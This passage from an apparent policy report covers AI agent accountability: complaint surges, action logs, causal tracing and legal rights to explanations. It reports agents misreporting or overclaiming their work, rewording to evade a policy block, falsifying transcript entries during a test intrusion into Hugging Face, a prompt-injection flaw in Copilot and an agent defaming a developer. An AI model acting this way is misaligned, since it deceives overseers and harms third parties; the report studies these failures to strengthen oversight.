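The CFPB's report confirms a very large rise, but gives different dates and a different explanation. It counts about 994,000 complaints in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The 2025 total is four times that of 2023 and nearly seven times that of 2021. A fivefold rise to the 2025 total would have started from about 1.3 million, so the comparison is probably between 2022 and 2025. The September 2026 date seems to be a mistake, or at least the annual report cannot support it, because its figures stop at the end of 2025.

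The report says the increases coincide with large language models (LLMs) and AI agents that let "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the CFPB also named credit repair organisations, businesses that dispute entries on people's credit reports. Credit and consumer reporting accounted for 88 per cent of the complaints in 2025. Complaints in that category had grown more than 37-fold since 2019, compared with about fourfold for all other categories combined. This concentration suggests a cause specific to credit reports, and credit repair is the obvious candidate. If the main cause were that ordinary people found complaints easier to write, the growth should be spread more evenly across categories.

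Fraud is harder to establish. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud, roughly 8 per cent of those they received, and one credit bureau made more than 90 per cent of these returns. That bureau may have been the main target, or it may be quicker to suspect fraud. Companies also reported giving some relief other than money, such as correcting a record, in 40 per cent of credit reporting complaints. That is a high share if the complaints were largely spurious, although a bureau might delete an accurate entry because disputing the complaint would cost more.

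Other explanations account for less of the increase. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* cites experts who blamed payment scams and publicity about the Trump administration's dismantling of the agency. Complaints about domestic money transfers rose from roughly 1,300 to 29,000 in the first half of 2025, but that is a tiny part of the 6.6 million complaints. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) also mentions tight household budgets. Publicity and tight budgets could have had a broader effect, but neither explains why complaints about credit reporting grew so much faster than all others.

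There is more direct evidence that people use AI to write these complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analysed 687,241 CFPB complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 and estimated that by the end of that period LLMs had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites work by Sang and Bae, who found in observational data and experiments that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT. But a person with a real grievance and a business filing thousands of disputes can both use AI, so an operator can't rely on an AI-text detector to decide which complaints to reject.

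*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is more cautious than Chen's report suggests. It collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which an official or a reputable source linked a surge in requests to AI. Government officials made that link in 58 of them. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. The paper says its method cannot show what caused the surges or how much AI contributed.

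Their cases also suggest that the half-hour per complaint in the staffing example may be too short. Requests became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some submissions to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. If AI-written complaints took an hour each, the 5,250 complaints in the middle column would need 42 people instead of 21.

### Coping with a flood without closing the channel

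Organisations can respond to a surge by discouraging complaints or by increasing their capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Fees, identity checks and limits on the number of requests are quick to introduce and usually work. But they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and limiting the number of requests doesn't make each one shorter.

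The CFPB now tells consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to it, and plans new authentication checks. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the changes are partly meant to protect the system from abuse. Sending people to the company first is reasonable when they know which company it is. Outsiders harmed by an unidentified agent often don't know, so a similar rule would leave them unable to begin a complaint. Charging outsiders a fee to complain is also hard to defend, because they got no benefit from the agent and never agreed to deal with it.

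Operators have an advantage over most public bodies because they can check a complaint against their own records. If the booking reference doesn't exist, or no agent touched that booking, an employee can say so in a short reply and invite a correction. If this settles each unfounded complaint in ten minutes, the workload in the middle column falls from 2,625 hours to about 960, and the staff needed from 21 people to eight. Staff have to search by booking, though, not by the complainant's name. The agent cancelled the colleague's seat while working for the manager, so a search of the colleague's account would find nothing and staff would wrongly dismiss his complaint.

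AI can help sort complaints. In 21 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge, nearly always for one step of the process. An operator could use one to group complaints about the same event, summarise long ones and pick out the urgent ones. A person should still decide each rejection, and someone else should fully review a random sample of the quick rejections. If two in a sample of 100 are wrong, then about 100 of 5,000 quick rejections probably are, and the operator should slow down and reopen the rest.

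## Keeping a record of what the agent did

Staff can check a complaint against the operator's records only if the operator kept the right ones. A log entry that records only the colleague's cancellation doesn't show whether a rule should have stopped it or whose software went wrong.

### What the record should contain

An action record needs seven kinds of entry to settle a dispute like this one. The table uses invented details to show what the travel company's record might contain.

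| Entry | In the booking case |
|---|---|
| Permission | The manager's login, and her consent for the agent to change or cancel her bookings |
| Inputs | Her message, and the airline's reply listing two passengers |
| Tool calls | "Cancel booking", with the booking reference but no passenger's name, then "buy seat" for Thursday |
| Versions | The model, the company's instructions to it and the connecting software in use that day |
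| Checkpoints | A rule to ask the user before any cancellation that costs money. The fee was zero, so the agent didn't ask |
| Outcome | The airline's confirmation that it cancelled two seats and sold one |
| Identifier | A reference number for the cancellation, which the colleague can quote |

Each entry needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that doesn't allow this, because it shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. The paper also proves that if a record omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent obeyed the rule, even if it contains many other events. Suppose the travel company forbids its agent to cancel a seat for anyone except the user. If the record doesn't list the passengers whose seats the agent cancelled,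 the company can't tell whether the agent broke that rule.

Failed attempts belong in the record too. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with different wording, and a person approves the second version. If the log contained only the final email, nobody could tell that the agent had got around a block. A missing checkpoint could also mean either that no check took place or that nobody recorded it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore links the entries so that an auditor can see which ones are missing.

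When one agent passes work to another, the handover needs its own log entry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging both agents' identities, the permission used, the time and the outcome, along with a workflow number for the whole job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records consistent. That works within one company, but if the travel company's agent dealt with an airline's agent, there might be no coordinator, and the two companies would have to agree on a shared workflow number in their contract.

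The identifier also has to reach the person who needs it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation ID to a problem report, which lets the company find the logs. The colleague had no conversation with the agent, so the airline's cancellation notice has to include the identifier.

### Tracing the cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

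- *System factors* come from how people built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

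Each suspected cause needs different evidence. The next table applies the framework to the cancelled booking.

| Suspected cause | Group | Record that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions told the agent to cancel and rebook instead of changing the ticket | System | System prompt and change log |
| The scaffolding dropped the second passenger's name | System | The scaffolding's inputs and outputs |
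| The manager's request was ambiguous | Contextual | Her exact message |
| The airline's tool can cancel only whole bookings | Contextual | The tool's version and documentation |
| The airline's reply listed only one passenger | Contextual | The reply as the airline sent it |
| The model received both names and cancelled both seats anyway | Cognitive | The model's full input, its tool call and any written reasoning |

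Several of these can be true at once. The airline's tool might cancel whole bookings by default, and the model might also have overlooked a warning. The cause determines who can prevent the next cancellation, since the travel company can rewrite its instructions but only the airline can change its tool.

Investigators can also rerun the event with a dummy booking if they have the same versions and settings. One rerun proves little because a model can act differently on the same input. But if the agent cancels both seats in most of 50 reruns, other travellers have probably lost seats too.

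Outsiders rarely have enough information to find out why an agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the flaw but not why Copilot followed the instructions. To explain that, investigators would need the email, the model's intermediate steps and the history of Microsoft's defences.

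### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's own account of what happened may be incomplete, although asking the agent or reading its final summary would be quicker than checking a record. The confirmation it sent to the manager was accurate about her flight but left out her colleague's.

Omissions like this are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews it claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. The study used only five tasks, all demanding, so the rates may not apply to a short job such as changing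 a flight. But nobody had pressed the agents to hide anything, and the correct information was in their logs.

Agents misreport their work in ordinary use as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work. The figure excludes false reports that developers didn't notice.

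Asking a second model to explain the action may not help. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested language models that explain the actions of an agent controlling electricity generation. When the agent did something objectively wrong, the models justified it 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The test covered three older models with 20 cases each, so current models may do better. But the wrong explanations were all fluent, so an employee would struggle to spot them without checking the log.

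Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence than a later explanation because the agent produced it before anyone complained, but it can still leave out what drove the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx noting that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may not need written reasoning for a task as simple as changing a flight.

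Written reasoning is therefore more useful to investigators when it contains a mistake than when it doesn't. If the agent wrote "both passengers are moving to Thursday" before it cancelled the booking, that probably explains the error. But if it didn't mention the colleague, investigators can't conclude that it missed his name.

### Protecting the record from changes

A log can also be unreliable if the agent can tamper with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let the independent evaluator METR examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents found a way to make one command appear in a transcript while a different one ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries,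 all on a small scale.

Those agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and a booking agent has no obvious reason to do the same. Even so, software outside the agent's control should write the record. The airline's entry is a useful check because neither the agent nor the travel company can edit it.

Operators may have a stronger motive than agents to change a record. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

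- **Level 0:** people can change entries without anyone noticing.
- **Level 1:** people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** each entry carries a code calculated from the previous one, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries without relying on the operator's system.

Even at level 3, a signature doesn't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. An operator that holds the signing key could also rewrite the whole record, unless someone else keeps a copy of the latest code.

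Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is small. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

Rebuilding a lost record is much harder. The same paper describes a method that uses hidden statistical marks to work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text. In tests it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. But it can't show what permission an agent had, and a cancelled booking leaves very little text to analyse.

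### What public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 63 public documents gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn about these records. It follows an action through seven stages, from the permission for it to a harmed person's chance to contest it. The stages include validation, which is a check by something sufficiently independent of the agent, and recovery, which means stopping, undoing or compensating for the action's effect.

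| Stage | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Action (use of tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Trace | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows each add up to 62 because the stage didn't apply to one document. Documents in the middle column often mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects someone can undo. The one clear account of contestation comes from general work on AI design, not a document about running agents.

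The audit has serious limits. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. One person did the coding, and another might have drawn the line between "clearly" and "partly" differently. The audit also can't show what operators do in private.

Forty-six of the documents are research papers, and a paper about how well an agent uses a browser has no reason to describe a complaints process. The other 17, which include technical documentation and governance frameworks, are a fairer test, but they show a similar pattern. Eleven clearly describe the use of tools and nine describe traces. Checkpoints, independent validation and contestation are each clearly described in only one document, and recovery in none.

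The seven stages can also be used to examine a single action. In the booking case, the trace is complete, but the checkpoint failed because the rule applied only to the fee. If the colleague never receives the reference number, contestation also fails, and the complete trace does not help him.

### Who should see which part

Because the full record contains private data, Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier. For the cancelled booking, they could look like this:

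| Reader | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Developer | The model's input and output around the cancellation, the versions and any errors, with codes in place of names |
| Operator | The full record, open only to the staff who handle the complaint or fix the fault |
| Auditor | The permission, the rules in force, the checkpoint result, any human approvals, proof that nobody altered the record, and a sample of similar cancellations |
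| Complainant | The time of the cancellation, the fact that an agent made it, the authority it relied on, the company responsible, the reference number and how to get the seat back |

The manager should also see what the agent did in her name, including the cancellation that her confirmation message left out.

The complainant's view of the record needs particular care because he can't compare it with the full version. Software should fill it in from the stored entries, since a summary by the agent could repeat the original omission. An auditor can then check a sample of these views against the full records. The company can't fully protect the other traveller's privacy, because with only two people on the booking, the complainant will guess whose request led to the cancellation. It can still withhold her messages and her reason for travelling on Thursday.

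### Surveillance, retention and secrecy

Employers can also use a detailed action record to watch their staff. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that record-keeping changes the work, because organisations reshape tasks to make them easier to track and employees adjust their behaviour in response. Their survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that employees resist such practices. An office agent that reads shared files would log the words of people who never used it. If managers could search that log for performance reviews, staff would have a reason to keep important decisions out of it, making it less useful for complaints.

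Operators can reduce these risks by limiting who can search the record and for what purpose. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also suggests redacting sensitive content, limiting how long the operator keeps the record, or storing only summaries. Redaction has to leave enough information to test the rules. If the company deletes both passengers' names, nobody can see that the agent cancelled someone else's seat. Replacing each name with a different code would preserve that fact.

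Retention periods are a harder problem because some harms surface late. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some approved customers. If the agent cancelled the colleague's seat six weeks before the flight, a 30-day log would have been deleted by the time he reached the airport.

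The retention period should therefore depend on when a harmed person is likely to find out about the harm. The travel company could keep the permission, tool calls, checkpoints and outcome until several months after the flight, and delete the conversation and written reasoning sooner. Deleting those early may make it impossible to find out why the model made the mistake, but the remaining entries would still show that the colleague is owed a seat.

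Developers may also want to keep system prompts and written reasoning secret from competitors. The arrangement used in the Hugging Face investigation may be a workable compromise. OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts on its premises, but limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning for intellectual property reasons. OpenAI could also remove other non-public information from the report, though METR stated that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. This arrangement depended on OpenAI's consent, and few complaints could justify the effort. The colleague's complaint doesn't require it, because his case rests on a tool call and a permission, which would reveal little in the way of trade secrets.

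A good record can also prove that the operator was at fault. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting and sharing what happened. An operator might decide to log less, especially if courts don't hold missing evidence against it. But then it couldn't quickly dismiss false complaints, or show that the airline's tool caused the cancellation. An operator that rarely faces complaints may still prefer to log less, so regulators or business customers should set the minimum contents of the record before anything goes wrong.

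## Giving reasons when the operator cannot explain the decision

An action record can show that an agent refused someone's application, what data it read and what instructions it had, without showing why the model refused. Several laws entitle the person to a *statement of reasons*, a notice explaining what the operator decided about them, on what ground, and how they can challenge it. But these laws largely do not specify what should happen to a decision when the operator has no true reason to give.

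### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. There must be a decision about the person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
2. The decision must be "based solely on automated processing". If an employee weighs up the case and could decide differently, Article 22 doesn't apply. An employee who only passes on the computer's answer probably makes no difference.
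3. The decision must have a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

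People need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it well, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide this information. For an agent, the controller will usually be the operator.

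Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get reasons from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. People could be left without reasons in the same way when an operator's agent relies on a verdict from another company's agent.

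### The refused phone contract

The leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secret protection covered everything it had not already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

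In October 2019 the Austrian court found that CK could not understand her score from this. Its decision became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the agency had done enough.

CK challenged the city's refusal, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had cost her the contract.

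The Court of Justice held that, however complex the processing, people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK wouldn't be able to tell from a formula with twenty weighted terms which of them mattered most, and the equivalent for a language model would be billions of numbers. The Vienna court could instead accept a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. The agency also had to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the one it had shown CK.

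The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An operator therefore can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its system prompt confidential.

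This ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court found in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 contract.

### A refused tenant and a defamed stranger

Suppose a letting company's agent reads rental applications, checks credit reports and emails the applicants it turns down. It refuses a nurse, and no employee sees her application. Her case meets the first two conditions of Article 22 and probably the third, although the company could argue that losing one flat among many is not significant. In CK's case, the Court applied the rules on automated decisions without discussing whether a €10 contract was significant enough.

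The company then needs one of the three exceptions, most likely the one for contracts. It is disputed whether automation is "necessary" for a tenancy when an employee could have read the application. If no exception applies, the refusal was unlawful from the start, however well the company explains it.

How hard a decision is to explain depends on the agent's instructions. If the company told the agent to reject any applicant whose rent would exceed a third of their income, and the record shows a calculated figure of 38 per cent, the company can explain the decision briefly and accurately. If the instruction was only to choose reliable tenants, the company knows what the agent read but not how the model weighed it. The company could ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer is weak evidence because it may be a plausible story made up afterwards, not a description of the principles actually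 applied.

The nurse's right to an explanation weakens if an employee reads the agent's recommendation and actually makes the decision. She can still ask for a copy of her data, but the company no longer clearly has to explain the agent's logic to her. This gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person improves the decision.

The rules fit much less well when an agent publishes false accusations about a stranger, as in Scott Shambaugh's case. Publishing an opinion about someone is not obviously a decision about them in the way that refusing a loan is, though a person in his position in the EU could argue that the agent evaluated their behaviour and that the post damaged their career. If Article 22 doesn't apply, the right to an explanation of the logic probably doesn't either.

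The GDPR also gives the stranger rights that don't depend on a decision. Once he has found the operator, he can ask what data it holds about him and where the data came from. He can also have false data corrected or, in some cases, erased. These rights are subject to exemptions for journalism and free expression. They would help him more than reasons would, because whether an accusation is false doesn't depend on why the agent made it.

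The colleague who lost his plane seat falls in between. The cancellation affected him, but the agent was deciding about the manager's flight. He might persuade a court that cancelling a booking with his name on it was also a decision about him, but he would get a seat much sooner by asking for one.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the situations in which organisations may make them. Organisations could make automated decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them instead. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) criticises the change as a move away from a general prohibition.

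The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that dropped the new structure. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that the prohibition would stay, with its exceptions. But it also supported the Commission's position that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if automation wasn't the only way to make it. That would settle the dispute about the nurse's tenancy largely in the letting company's favour, though she would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal. A lobbying letter, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the Council's version was practically the same as the current law.

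The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would also let organisations refuse a request for data if they can demonstrate abusive intent, such as when a person offers to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. An operator might try to call it abuse if a complainant asks for reasons and a refund in the same email, so it is safer to keep the two requests clearly separate.

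The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expects to agree its own in February. The two institutions can begin to negotiate only after that. Until they adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Other rights to reasons in Europe

The UK has already loosened its rule. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have let organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone without relying on one of the three exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token click doesn't count as involvement. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention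 and contest the result. Ministers can add detail through regulations under Article 22D. In the UK, the nurse could no longer object that an agent had decided alone, but she could insist that a person look at her case.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps such as ride-hailing and delivery services, is much more specific. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses payment, must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who is trained and authorised to deal with it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible,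 pay adequate compensation.

These rights also apply when an automated system only supported the decision, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee approve the result. The letting company might be able to do that under the GDPR. The directive is therefore a better model for agents, though it covers only platform workers.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act similarly applies when an organisation makes a decision based on an AI system's output, even if a person was involved. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes assessing creditworthiness but not choosing private tenants. The nurse could use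 Article 86 if the agent assessed her credit, but probably not if it only compared her references. *Section 4*, an online guide to the Act's remedies, describes the remedies as the part of the Act that individuals can invoke directly.

It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. On 29 June 2026 the Council approved amendments to the Act that, according to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026), postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which is covered by the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so on a strict reading the right already exists. But an operator could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Anyone building a complaint channel should therefore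 be ready to give these explanations now, but a complainant can't safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Rights to reasons in the United States

The US has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. The most useful rule covers credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant they can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. These requirements apply even if the lender doesn't understand its own model. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

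Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers tenants as well as borrowers. A landlord who turns someone down wholly or partly because of a report from an outside agency must name that agency. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the landlord used a credit score, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. But the landlord doesn't have to explain the refusal. If the landlord's AI agent relied only on the application form, this law doesn't require a notice.

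People's rights when government agencies use AI have changed repeatedly. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, describe a 2024 federal memorandum that required agencies to notify people about AI and offer an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 removed the notice and the opt-out. They also found that North Carolina's framework tells agencies to notify people affected by AI but gives those people no enforceable right to be notified. Colorado's right to human review, by contrast, will belong to the person affected.

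The table applies these rules to the nurse and to a stranger whom an agent has defamed.

| Rule | Refused tenant | Defamed stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation and human intervention, if no employee really took part | Probably no explanation; may get the data corrected or erased |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision, and human intervention | Probably nothing |
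| Platform Work Directive | Nothing | Nothing, unless a platform suspends him because of the post |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, if the agent assessed her credit | Nothing |
| US credit rules (Regulation B) | Generally nothing, since a tenancy is not credit | Nothing |
| US credit reporting rules | Name of the agency and a copy of the report, if the landlord used one | Nothing, unless the post ends up in such a report |

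### Offering a counterfactual instead

Suppose the letting company told its agent only to choose reliable tenants, and honestly can't say why it refused the nurse. One option is to find out what would have changed the result. The company runs her application through the agent again, 50 times as she submitted it and 50 times with each change. These results are invented:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 50 runs |
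|---|---|
| As submitted | 46 |
| Income €300 a month higher | 6 |
| A surname that suggests a different ethnic group | 44 |

The company can now tell her that a higher income would probably have got her the flat, so she can look for a cheaper one or add a guarantor. This finding comes from an experiment, which makes it better evidence than the agent's own explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU has accepted in principle that such information can be a sufficient explanation for credit profiling.

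But a counterfactual is not necessarily the reason for the decision. A longer employment history might also have changed the result, and the company can choose which change to mention. It has an incentive to mention income and leave out anything embarrassing. The test is also weak evidence about discrimination. The gap between 46 and 44 refusals could be chance, but 50 runs of each version can't rule out that the surname changes the refusal rate by as much as 16 percentage points. To detect a difference of four points reliably, the company would need nearly 900 runs of each version.

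A counterfactual explanation is nearly useless to a stranger defamed by an agent. Shambaugh could have learned from one that the agent would not have attacked him if he had accepted its code, but he presumably knew that already.

### Cancelling the decision and having a person decide

The company could instead set the refusal aside and ask an employee to decide from the original application. This doesn't require an explanation of the model, so the company can be honest in its notice to the nurse. It would list the data the agent used, quote the agent's instruction, admit that it can't tell how the model weighed them, and name the employee who will decide again.

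This doesn't have to cancel out the benefit of using an agent. If the agent refuses 1,000 applicants a month, a tenth of them ask for a fresh decision and each decision takes half an hour, the company needs 50 hours of staff time, compared with 500 if employees decided all 1,000 cases.

There are serious objections to relying on a fresh decision. The employee may simply repeat the agent's answer, a problem that researchers have measured in experiments on human reviewers. The flat may also have been let to someone else by then. Cancelling another family's tenancy would be unfair to them, so the company would have to keep the flat free for a day or two after each refusal, or promise the nurse the next similar one. A fresh decision also helps only people who ask for it, so if the agent has been rejecting one ethnic group, most of the victims will get nothing.

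### Making the operator prove its case

When a company cannot explain a refusal, courts could require it to prove that the refusal was lawful. There is a precedent in the Danfoss case of 1989, in which a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system that its workers could not understand, and women earned about 7 per cent less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large group, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

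The argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is even stronger with agents, because the company chose the agent, wrote its instructions and holds the record, while the nurse has only one email. A company that expects to bear this burden also has a reason to keep good records and test its agent before anyone complains.

The main difficulty is that an unexplained refusal may still be legal. A landlord may turn someone down for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, so shifting the burden of proof helps only when the company might have broken a legal rule. Even then, the nurse has to go to court, and she may need statistics about other applicants before the burden shifts, as the Danish workers did. An honest company could also lose because it can't prove a negative about a model that somebody else built. That seems acceptable to me if the company could have tested the agent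 and didn't, but harsh if it ran thousands of tests and found nothing wrong. Product liability law has similar presumptions for people claiming compensation.

### Banning the agent from deciding

A legislator could also forbid operators to use an agent for decisions they can't explain. The Platform Work Directive already contains such a rule, under which only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. A ban is the only option that protects people who never complain, and it applies before anyone has lost a home or an income.

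The case against a ban is that people don't always know their own reasons either. An employee who glances at the nurse's application and rejects it may write "insufficient income" because it sounds respectable. A ban might therefore replace an agent that can be tested thousands of times with a person who can't be. A company could also evade the ban by hiring someone to approve whatever the agent recommends.

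A narrower ban would let agents accept people but not refuse them. This works well for refunds, where one customer's refund doesn't prevent another's, but badly for flats, where accepting one applicant means refusing everyone else.

### Which consequence fits which case

For someone like the nurse, the best default is a fresh decision by a person, which gives her a real chance of getting a flat within days. A counterfactual is worth including in the notice, as long as the company labels it as a test result, not as the reason. The burden of proof should shift when there are signs of discrimination, since reviewing one application can't reveal a pattern. A ban makes most sense when even a quick correction would come too late, as when an agent could evict a family or cut off someone's only income.

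A stranger defamed by an agent's post needs a simpler rule, because hardly any existing rights to reasons apply to him. Once he complains, a person at the operator should read the post and either adopt it as their own statement, accepting legal responsibility for it, or take it down.

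## Having the decision reviewed again

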